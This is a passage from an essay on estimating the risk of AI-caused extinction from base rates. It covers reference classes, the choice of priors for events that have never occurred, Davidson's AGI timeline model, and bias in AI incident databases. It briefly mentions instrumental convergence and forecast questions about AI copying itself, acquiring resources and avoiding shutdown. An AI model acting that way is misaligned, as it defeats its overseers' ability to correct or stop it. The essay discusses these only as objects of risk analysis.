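Governments and corporations pool the minds of many people, so they are arguably the only superhuman intelligences we have encountered. Freitas-Groff used them to estimate control over resources, with an average of 20 percent over fifty years. Freitas-Groff also considered counting the loss of minority languages as a kind of extinction, but rejected the idea because most speakers survive and join another culture.

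### Dividing by eight or by 450

About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) went extinct soon after humans reached them. On its own, this record gives a base rate of 50 percent. But humans are not the only intelligent species to have appeared, and Freitas-Groff could find no other species that had caused widespread extinctions. If the other species in the class caused none, the average is 50 percent divided by the number of species in the class, counting humans. That number is eight for great apes and about 450 for primates. The table shows the effect on three measures. For genera (groups of related species), the divisors are 4 for great apes and 72 for primates.

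| Measure | Humans only | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species lost | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera lost | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Mammal species projected to be lost within 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.035% |

The top row goes from 50 percent to 0.11 percent without any new evidence about mammoths or AI. Only the membership rule has changed.

There are arguments on both sides of that rule. Freitas-Groff cites Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, for the observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never had control over the fate of mice. Greater intelligence is clearly not enough to give a species that control, which favors including the other apes. But the one species that has caused mass extinctions is also the most intelligent, and superhuman AI would be more intelligent still. That favors counting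 only humans, or even treating the rate based on humans alone as too low.

The exact divisors are unreliable because they depend on how zoologists classify species. Before zoologists recognized a third orangutan species in 2017, the same method would have divided by seven and given 7.1 percent. A forecaster could avoid this problem by estimating the chance that superhuman AI would share whatever made humans so much more destructive than other apes. Someone who thinks that chance is 30 percent, and that other apes cause no extinctions, gets 30 percent of 50 percent, or 15 percent. The 30 percent is still a judgment, but people can debate it directly.

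A narrower reference class is other human species, such as Neanderthals. They probably competed with our ancestors for the same food and land, much as people might compete with AI for resources, so this class resembles the AI case more closely. But we know of fewer than twenty such species, and researchers still disagree about whether our ancestors or a changing climate drove them to extinction.

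The megafauna extinctions were spread over about 36,000 years, but Freitas-Groff needed a rate for a fifty-year period. AI would cause almost no extinctions in fifty years if it affected the world at the speed of a biological species, but it could cause as many as occurred over the full 36,000 years if its pace depended on how much computation it performed. The fifty-year estimates give weight to both possibilities.

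### How the weights affect the answer

Freitas-Groff set weights using three rules. Measures get equal weight by default. Measures that largely repeat one another share their weight, so counting megafauna by both species and genus does not double the weight on megafauna. A class gets extra weight if the intuitive case for it is strong enough. The species class got the most weight, followed by known extinction threats, and the other classes got far less.

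With these weights, the overall estimate for fifty years is about 4 percent using arithmetic means and 0.03 percent using geometric means, a difference of more than a factor of 100 from the same data and weights. The arithmetic mean makes sense if each weight is the probability that a class is the right guide to AI, because the rules of probability then require an ordinary weighted average. A forecaster who uses the geometric mean needs a different justification.

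The weights also affect the result. If we combine only the species class, at 6.7 percent, and the known threats, at 0.0054 percent, an even split gives 3.3 percent. Putting nine-tenths of the weight on known threats lowers the answer to 0.7 percent, and nearly all of that still comes from the species class.

The range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 reflects different ways of interpreting and combining the classes. Individual measures run from zero to 67 percent, so some fall outside it. The method does not imply that the true risk probably lies within the range, so the range is not a confidence interval. Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough and invites readers to change the weights. Publishing the rate for each class lets them do this. A single blended number would not show which class was responsible for it.

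### Whether any of these classes is good enough

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor place forecasts on a spectrum, with coin tosses at one end because past results are a highly reliable guide to them. Estimates for car accidents might vary by 20 percent depending on which past drivers the insurer uses, but that is accurate enough for insurance. Geopolitical events are harder to forecast, and AI extinction is harder still, because in their view no proposed reference class bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

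Freitas-Groff has a partial answer to Narayanan and Kapoor on loss of control. One common argument for AI risk is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all tend to seek resources and protect themselves. If this holds for intelligent agents in general, it should also hold for intelligent animals, so their record is some evidence about whether to expect it from AI. The evidence is weak because AI systems are engineered rather than evolved. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on whether superintelligent AI will be built, because the extinction of the mammoths is not evidence about that. A forecaster has to estimate that probability separately.

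*Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) argues for dropping the term "outside view" because it had come to cover deference to other people, trend extrapolation, and even a feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. Kokotajlo's impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Research on forecasting supports reference classes, and Kokotajlo objects to people claiming that support for everything else they call an outside view. One reviewer of the post thought that banning the term went too far and that asking people which method they meant would be enough. Kokotajlo called this sensible but still favored dropping the term.

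Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thinks that much of what people call reference class forecasting is also mislabeled. In the experiments that support the method, the new case came from the same source as the old ones, as when people predict how late they will buy Christmas presents from how late they bought them in previous years. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other. Kokotajlo agrees, and describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards for the number and similarity of its cases.

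By this rule, comparing AI with the great apes is an analogy, because AI would differ from any ape far more than apes differ from each other. The rule can help identify bad comparisons, but passing it is weak evidence that a class is useful, because a class can pass just because its members have little in common. For example, asteroids, exploding stars and engineered germs are so different from each other that AI hardly stands out among them, but that doesn't make them a good guide to AI.

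The line between a reference class and an analogy isn't sharp, because even predicting this Christmas from the last ten assumes that nothing important has changed. Yudkowsky had earlier complained that people use the outside view to shut down arguments. Freitas-Groff responds that reference classes should start a discussion rather than end it.

Critics also object that each side picks the class it likes, which is known as "reference class tennis". Freitas-Groff concedes that there are many classes to choose from but thinks the exercise is still informative, because it shows which class a forecaster needs to reach an extreme answer. Only the human record with megafauna gave an extinction probability in the middle or upper double digits. Someone who starts at 50 percent therefore has to defend that comparison, including the decision to leave out the other apes.

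Track records can't show which side chooses reference classes better, because errors about rare events barely change a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who knows every true probability with one who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would have the better Brier score.

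### An experiment with two opposing groups

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The concerned participants were domain experts, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, meaning people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. All 22 participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

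The participants read background material, held video calls and argued online for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the skeptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Much of this small convergence had other causes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans appeared.

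The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. Their different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the gap. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points.

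Longer-term expectations mattered more. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the skeptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause severe harm, including extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, within the next thousand years. The skeptics put the probability at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent.

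The disagreement also went beyond AI. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The two groups were also, in effect, using different reference classes. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species.

That difference could be large enough to produce the whole gap. At the end of the study, the concerned group's median was about 170 times the skeptics'. In Freitas-Groff's figures, the arithmetic mean for newly capable species is more than 1,000 times the mean for known extinction threats. But the study can't show that participants chose a class first. Some may have reached their conclusions in other ways and then found a class that fit them. The organizers recruited people who disagreed strongly, so the results don't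 show how common either starting point is.

The concerned group's final forecast of 20 percent is above the top of Freitas-Groff's range, although it covers a slightly broader outcome and a later date. To start that high from reference classes alone, a forecaster would have to rely heavily on the human record and give little weight to the other apes. The forecaster could instead start lower and raise the forecast with case-specific evidence other than AI's superior intelligence, which is already built into the species class.

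## Estimating a rate when the event has never occurred

Freitas-Groff's estimate of 3.9 percent for past inventions comes from a standard method for estimating the probability of an event that has never occurred. Forecasters need such a method because a short record without the event doesn't justify a probability of zero. For example, someone who has seen the sun rise three times shouldn't be certain that it will rise a fourth time.

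### From no events to a probability

Suppose an event could have happened on n occasions, or trials, and never did. The simplest model gives every trial the same unknown probability p, and treats the trials as independent of one another for any given p. The forecaster describes their uncertainty about p with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose height at p is proportional to

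p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

The numbers a and b set its shape, and its average is a/(a + b). For any given p, the probability of n trials without an event is (1 − p)^n. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) × (1 − p)^n = p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−1)

The result is another Beta distribution, with b + n in place of b. Its average is the probability that the event happens on the next trial:

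P(event on next trial) = a / (a + b + n)

We can think of the forecaster as adding imaginary trials to the real ones, a with the event and b without it. The resulting estimate is a weighted average of the prior estimate and the observed frequency. Insurance actuaries use the same form in credibility theory.

Setting a and b to 1 makes every value of p equally likely at the start and gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the event occurs on the next trial. This is Laplace's rule of succession. The philosopher John Norton recounts that Laplace applied the same reasoning to sunrises. Laplace dated the start of history to five thousand years ago, about 1.8 million days, and expressed the probability of another sunrise as a wager. The Jeffreys prior sets a and b to 0.5, which puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1 and gives a next-trial probability of 0.5/(n + 1).

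The rule of three gives an upper bound instead of a best estimate. If p were 3/n, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing no events in n trials, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95 percent upper limit. (It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.)

| Method | Result after 50 trials with no events |
|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0% |
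| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/51 = 1.0% |
| Laplace's rule | 1/52 = 1.9% |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3/50 = 6% |

The upper bound also depends on the prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that only two of the common priors meant to express ignorance, Laplace's and one other, agree with the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior gives an upper bound of just under 4 percent for the same 50 trials. Of these priors, Tuyl and colleagues favor Laplace's.

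### Why the prior matters so much

A record with no events is good evidence against high values of p. If p were 6 percent, 50 trials would pass without an event only about 5 percent of the time. This would happen 95 percent of the time if p were 1 in 1,000, and almost always if it were 1 in a million. The record therefore barely distinguishes between those two values, and the forecaster's prior largely determines how much weight each gets.

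With no events observed, Laplace's rule gives about twice the rate that the Jeffreys prior does, whether there have been 50 trials or 5,000. Observing a few events would bring the two estimates closer. If the event had happened in 10 of the 50 trials, Laplace's rule would give 21.2 percent and the Jeffreys prior 20.6 percent.

Physicists face the same problem when a detector records no events. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable solution in classical statistics, which doesn't use priors, and compared several priors instead.

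A forecaster who avoids the choice by using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can get misleading results when that number goes into a further calculation, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Suppose none of ten independent hazards has occurred in 50 years, and the forecaster gives each one a 6 percent chance of occurring next year. The chance of at least one is then 46 percent, which is hard to believe after 50 years with none. Winkler and colleagues recommend including all the available information in the prior and keeping the whole posterior distribution, not just its upper end.

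Some decisions don't require a full prior. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) reduces the expert's task to judging whether certain "borderline" priors are plausible. For example, suppose a regulator will act if the risk on the next trial is above 1 percent. If a is 1 and there have been 50 trials without an event, the risk is above 1 percent only if the probability before any trials was above 1 in 50, so that is all the expert has to judge.

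### What counts as a trial

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial, and Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 10 in 21, or about 48 percent. Dividing the decade more finely moves the answer toward 50 percent.

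They disagree because applying Laplace's rule to different units means starting from different priors. Before seeing any data, the first seismologist gives a 1 in 2 chance of an earthquake in a decade, and the second gives 10 in 11. Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on the unit by letting the divisions become infinitely fine. After T years without an event,

P(no event in the next t years) = T / (T + t)

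This formula also works for other time spans. After 50 years without an event, the chance of one is 2 percent in the next year, 17 percent in the next ten years and 50 percent in the next fifty. Multiplying the yearly chance, 1/51 before rounding, by fifty would give 98 percent, which is clearly wrong. Compounding the yearly chance, with 1 − (1 − 1/51)^50, gives about 63 percent. Compounding is correct if the forecaster knows the yearly rate. If the rate is uncertain, each further year without an event is evidence that it is low, so the chance over fifty years is smaller.

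The formula still contains one imaginary event, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that its estimates are too high when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Like Laplace's rule, it also implies that the event will certainly happen eventually, because T/(T + t) shrinks toward zero as t grows. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an adjusted rule that leaves some probability that the event never happens, and Wagenmakers (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, considers such adjustments closer to common sense.

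Counting model releases instead of years can change the forecast with better justification than counting months, which only divides the same record differently, because the number of releases varies from year to year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers have released 500 AI models over ten years without a catastrophe and will release another 200 next year. With years as trials, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 12 chance of a catastrophe next year, or 8 percent. With releases as trials, it gives 200/701, or 29 percent, because next year will have four times as many releases as the average past year.

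The right unit for counting trials depends on how the event could happen. Releases make sense if the danger comes from what users do with a model, and training runs make more sense if a model could cause harm before its release. If only the most capable models are dangerous, most of the 500 releases were not trials. It is best to choose the unit, like the rules for membership of a reference class, before seeing what answer it gives.

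### When the trials are not independent

Models from the same developer often share training methods, data and safeguards. Suppose 50 releases belong to five families, and whatever could cause a catastrophe is either present in every model of a family or absent from all. The 50 releases then amount to five trials. Laplace's rule gives a 14 percent chance of catastrophe for the next family. If all 50 releases were independent, it would give 1.9 percent for the next release. The 95 percent upper bound rises from about 6 percent with 50 independent trials to 45 percent with five.

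In practice, systems in the same family share some but not all causes of failure, so the effective number of trials is probably between five and 50. Statisticians usually measure this kind of dependence by checking whether events cluster, which is impossible when no events have occurred. The forecaster has to estimate the number from what is known about how the systems resemble each other.

### Past inventions

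Freitas-Groff applied the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), to past inventions that might have seemed threatening. The estimated probability of extinction over fifty years was 0.61 percent when counting individual inventions and 6.33 percent when counting categories. Under the formula, these figures imply about 81 inventions and seven categories. The table shows what other priors would give for the same counts. The last column uses a prior that starts at 1 in 300, with *a* = 1.

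| Number of trials, with no extinctions | Jeffreys prior | Laplace's rule | Prior starting at 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 81 inventions | 0.61% | 1.2% | 0.26% |
| About 7 categories | 6.3% | 11% | 0.33% |

All six numbers rest on the same observation, that no invention has killed everyone. Grouping the inventions into categories raises the Jeffreys estimate tenfold without adding any evidence of danger. Listing another 81 harmless inventions would halve the lower estimate. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the estimates depend heavily on the prior.

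The Jeffreys prior also starts from an average of 50 percent. The 6.33 percent comes from assuming that each category of threatening invention had an even chance of ending humanity, then updating on seven categories that did not. Few people would accept that assumption if asked directly.

Freitas-Groff also calculated upper bounds on the risk that depend on how many inventions or categories are counted, but not on a prior. If the risk were above 5.5 percent per invention, or above 49 percent per category, a record with no extinctions would have less than a 1 percent chance. Even these bounds take the record at face value, although nobody would have survived to record an extinction.

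### Davidson's priors for artificial general intelligence

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2021) applied the same mathematics to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and had since learned only how much effort was going into it and that AGI had not arrived.

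Laplace's rule treats the 64 years to 2020 as 64 failures. It gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given a 50 percent chance of success in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly, so Davidson replaced the rule with a more general one:

P(success on next trial) = 1 / (N + n/v)

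Here 1/N is the probability of success on the first trial, and n is the number of failures so far. The number of "virtual successes", v, is the same as a in the earlier formula, and a smaller v makes the estimate fall faster after failures. Davidson preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1. When v is 1, a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 gives an even chance of success within 299 trials.

Davidson estimated the first-trial probability from four reference classes, treating each year as one trial. Scientific fields pursuing an ambitious but feasible technology suggested 1 in 300 on a conservative reading and 1 in 50 on an optimistic one. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggested less than 1 in 130. Mathematical conjectures, which had the best data but resembled AGI least, had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. The fourth class, fields trying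 to build a transformative technology, suggested an upper limit of about 1 in 100, because a high annual chance of success in every such field would produce implausibly many of these technologies in a decade. Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak, and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the central value.

The forecaster also has to choose when to start counting failures. The table gives the probability of AGI by 2036 for three start dates, with v set to 1.

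| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 19% | 12% | 0.23% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 8.9% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.20% |

Computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable around 2000, so earlier failures might be weak evidence about later chances. The case for starting in 5000 BC is that people have always tried to automate their work, but the 5000 BC column counts a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted years by technological progress, the time before 1956 amounted to only 139 trials, and the central estimate was 3.1 percent.

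The start date hardly matters in the bottom row unless it is thousands of years ago, because someone who expected a very long wait learns little from 64 failures. Davidson concluded that decades of failure alone cannot justify a very low forecast for AGI. Such a forecast has to come mostly from a low first-trial probability.

Counting each year as one trial also ignores how much work is done in that year. Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years of work that AI researchers had ever done. The number of AI researchers was growing by about 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for American research in general, so trials were accumulating unusually fast, and the central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose to 8 percent. Defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop an AI system raised it to 15 percent, partly because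 a later start date suited that definition better. Davidson then combined several versions of the model, gave 10 percent initial weight to AGI being impossible, and reached an overall estimate of 8 percent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 percent.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post explaining the framework, objected that research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the method useless. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection. The model can also be read as a direct statement of how much time or effort AGI might take, without referring to trials. Davidson also tested versions in which AGI required several separate achievements, which makes success in the first few years very unlikely. With 100 required achievements and the same chance of AGI within the first century, the estimate for 2036 rose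 from 4.2 to 6.9 percent. The exact shape of the model therefore matters less than the first-trial probability, which remains hard to choose.

Independence is a strong assumption in these versions too. Suppose three achievements are still missing after 64 years, and Laplace's rule gives each a 20 percent chance by 2036. If they are independent, the chance that all three happen by then is 0.8 percent. Davidson points out that the answer would be the same if researchers had started with 1,000 achievements and had finished 997, because the model doesn't use those successes to update the chances of the last three.

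### Using the failures twice

The formula counts failures correctly only if the first-trial probability is the one the forecaster would have chosen before any failures happened. Davidson states this requirement for the initial weights on different versions of the model, which should ignore the failure to develop AGI by 2020. The requirement is hard to meet because anyone choosing these numbers already knows about the failures.

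Suppose a forecaster in 1956 would have chosen 1 in 20 as the first-trial probability of AGI. After 64 yearly failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 84, and the chance by 2036 is 16 percent. But the forecaster notices that 1 in 20 would have made AGI 77 percent likely by 2020, decides it was too optimistic, and lowers the first-trial probability to 1 in 84. Updating this new probability on the same 64 failures counts them twice, and lowers the forecast to 1 in 148 for the next year and 10 percent by 2036.

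Davidson came close to counting the same failures twice. One version of the model started with a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 10, the failures up to 2020 raised that chance to 67 percent. Davidson found such a large update implausible and called it a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1 in 20. But the size of the update depends on the failures, so this reasoning lets them influence the choice of first-trial probability before the formula counts them.

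A reasonable defense is that an implausible result can reveal that a prior never matched what the forecaster believed, and that a forecaster in 1956 could have learned the same thing by imagining failures. The central value of 1 in 300 is also based mainly on other technologies, so any double counting probably had little effect on the 8 percent estimate.

Forecasters can avoid counting the failures twice by setting the first-trial probability from cases other than AI and then applying the failures once. Alternatively, they can estimate today's rate directly and set n to zero. Davidson notes that, with v set to 1, starting at 1 in 10 and seeing ten failures gives the same forecasts as starting at 1 in 20 and seeing none. Likewise, someone who assigns a low catastrophe risk to AI releases because past releases were harmless has already used that record, and shouldn't lower the risk again for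 each of those releases.

### What has happened since 2021

Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about what AI systems could do and how close they were to AGI. As a result, another year without AGI can only lower the model's probability of AGI in the next year. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0 to 4.6 percent.

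AI systems improved enormously in those same years. Davidson had listed scientific research among the tasks at which AI was not close to human performance. By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and were doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. In the model's lower spending scenario, the largest training run would cost $100 million in 2036, but developers passed that figure within a few years.

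A forecaster who counted only failures would therefore have become more skeptical while the evidence was making AGI look more likely. The 8 percent is now useful mainly as an example of the method. An estimate of the probability that AGI will arrive, such as one used to estimate the risk of extinction by 2070, should rely mostly on evidence about current systems and their rate of progress.

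## Checking how the cases in the record were selected

Calculating a rate from past cases requires assuming that the record contains harmful and harmless cases in their true proportions. Often it doesn't, because the outcome of a case affects whether anyone records it, remembers it or survives to describe it. This selection effect can make the rate too high or too low, and collecting more cases in the same way doesn't remove it.

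### Reporting

Suppose 1,000 companies use an AI system and 20 of them suffer harm, a true rate of 2 percent. Journalists and researchers record 80 percent of the harmful cases, which is 16, but only 10 percent of the harmless ones, which is 98. Anyone who calculates a rate from the record gets 16 out of 114, or 14 percent.

A forecaster can undo this error without knowing both recording rates. Their ratio is enough:

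true odds = recorded odds ÷ (recording rate for harmful cases / recording rate for harmless cases)

The recorded odds of harm are 16 to 98, and harmful cases are eight times as likely as harmless ones to enter the record. Dividing by eight gives odds of 2 to 98, or a true rate of 2 percent. If the ratio were four, the true rate would be 3.9 percent. To estimate the ratio, the forecaster can draw a random sample from a complete list, such as a register of companies, find out what happened to each one, and compare the shares of harmful and harmless cases that appear in the record. Good outcomes can also be over-reported, as when developers announce the open mathematical problems that an AI system solved but not the ones it failed to solve.

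AI incident databases are harder to correct because they contain almost no harmless cases. They give a count, not a rate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that such a count mixes three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure means the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations with a chatbot. The last term is probably small. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and get it to a person who reports it. The database's contributors or software then have to find the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. If 70 percent of the incidents that reached each of these six filters passed it, the database would contain about 12 percent of all incidents.

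When Mengesha and colleagues checked the two best-known public databases, the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor listed 9,218. Volunteers supply the AI Incident Database, mostly with news articles they happen to read, and 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD uses language models to sort news stories automatically in four-day windows, so a later article about an old event can be counted as a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues still consider a database with some duplicates a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many incidents go unreported.

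Coverage is also uneven. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database, nearly all of them through reports in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking organizations. Freitas-Groff found that critical incidents were far more common at major AI companies than at AI companies in general, but part of that gap may exist because journalists watch the major companies more closely.

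We can't judge an incident's importance from its number of reports. The database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), associated higher report counts with more damaging or sensational incidents. But *From Incidents to Insights* found that a single prolific submitter often supplies many of an incident's reports, so the count partly reflects that person's effort.

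Sudden, dramatic harms are the most likely to enter a database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that subtle persuasion or dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that people also hide unauthorized use of AI at work or in their studies.

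A sudden disaster that killed thousands of people would almost certainly make the news, although investigators might not identify AI as the cause. The incidents missing from the record are therefore mostly smaller ones, which can make extrapolations to catastrophes too high. Suppose 1,000 incidents kill 1 to 9 people each, and incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in deaths. If the record includes 20 percent of these incidents and 80 percent of the 100 that kill 10 to 99 people, it shows 200 and 80. Someone who extends that pattern will expect 32 incidents with 100 to 999 deaths, when there are actually 10, and 13 with 1,000 to 9,999 deaths, when there is actually 1. Freitas-Groff's extrapolation from fatal AI incidents to human extinction could be too high for the same reason.

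Epidemiologists estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists. If one list has 100 cases, another has 60, and 30 appear on both, then the first list includes half of the cases on the second. If the lists are independent, the first probably includes about half of all cases, so the total would be about 200. AI incident databases draw on many of the same news stories, so an event missing from one is likely to be missing from the other. This method would therefore give too low a total for AI incidents.

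Trends are easier to estimate than levels, because a constant recording rate cancels out when we compare two years. But the forecaster still has to account for growing use. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in conversations where Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
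| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The risk per conversation had probably fallen by nearly half, but a forecaster who counted entries would conclude that the danger had grown almost tenfold. The last three rows are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59 percent probability that use rose while harm per conversation did not.

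The recording rate may also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention to AI brings in more reports as use grows, but journalists lose interest in incidents that have become routine. It says growing underreporting is probably by far the stronger effect. A company's own figures for misuse will also rise if it invests more in detection.

Mandatory reporting would help, but existing laws will add little to the public record. The EU AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, but doesn't require authorities to publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers and the most severe events, and it doesn't require public disclosure either.

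### Classes built from memorable outcomes

People sometimes answer warnings about AI with a list of feared technologies that turned out to be safe. Others point to the species that humans have displaced. Both lists include cases because of how they turned out, so the rate of disaster has to be zero on the first and 100 percent on the second.

Suppose scientists had warned of serious harm from 40 technologies and ten of them went on to cause it. The base rate is then 25 percent. Someone who collected only false alarms would get a rate of zero from 30 cases, while someone who collected only ignored warnings that came true, such as those about leaded gasoline, would get 100 percent from ten.

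The forecaster can test a class for this problem by asking whether a case with the opposite outcome could have entered it. If not, the forecaster can redefine membership by what people knew before the outcome. For technologies, the class could be every technology that a scientific body had warned about before a certain date, and the forecaster would then check what happened with each one.

For species, we can start with those that existed before the losses began. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* evaluated 29,400 vertebrate species and cites an estimate that about 543 have disappeared since 1900, or roughly 2 percent. That is far below 100 percent but still worrying, because if the species now on the brink also disappear by 2050, the total will be 1,058, compared with about nine at the natural rate of extinction.

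The megafauna record partly passes the test because it includes the large species that survived the arrival of humans. But a forecaster who leaves out the other apes because only humans caused extinctions is still selecting cases by their outcome.

Decisions made before a trial can also make the record look too good. *Strategic Sample Selection* gives an example in which the healthiest patients take a new treatment. This makes good results more likely, but weaker evidence that the treatment works. Similarly, if developers release only the AI models that pass their safety tests, a clean record of releases is weak evidence about the models they hold back.

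Even when a class has fixed membership, its rate reflects any precautions people took after the warnings. That rate already describes feared technologies with ordinary precautions, so the forecaster shouldn't lower it again just because people will take ordinary precautions with AI.

### Nobody is left to record an extinction

If humans had gone extinct, nobody would be here to study the record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that Earth's history therefore makes some natural catastrophes look rarer than they are. The "shadow" is the set of past events that nobody could find because they would have prevented observers from existing.

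Their simplest example is a supervolcanic eruption with a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years, which humans would have a 10 percent chance of surviving. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. On 500 of them the volcano doesn't erupt, and people survive on 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50 have an eruption in their past, or 1 in 11. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. If P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it, this factor is

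(1 − P + PQ) / Q

It grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in probability estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. They expect the bias to affect hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, have an uncertain frequency, and are known mostly from evidence on Earth. Craters on the Moon could in theory provide a less biased record of asteroid impacts, but scientists can't yet date enough of them precisely.

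Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because survival is itself evidence that disasters are rare. To extend the example, suppose people have survived 22 periods of a million years and find two eruptions, a frequency of 1 in 11. Among survivors, that frequency is about 15 times as probable if the true chance per period is 1 in 2 as if it is 1 in 11. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as probable if the true chance is 1 in 11 as if it is 1 in 2. Together, the evidence favors 1 in 11 by about 5,000 to 1.

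The general formula shows why the observed frequency needs no correction. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

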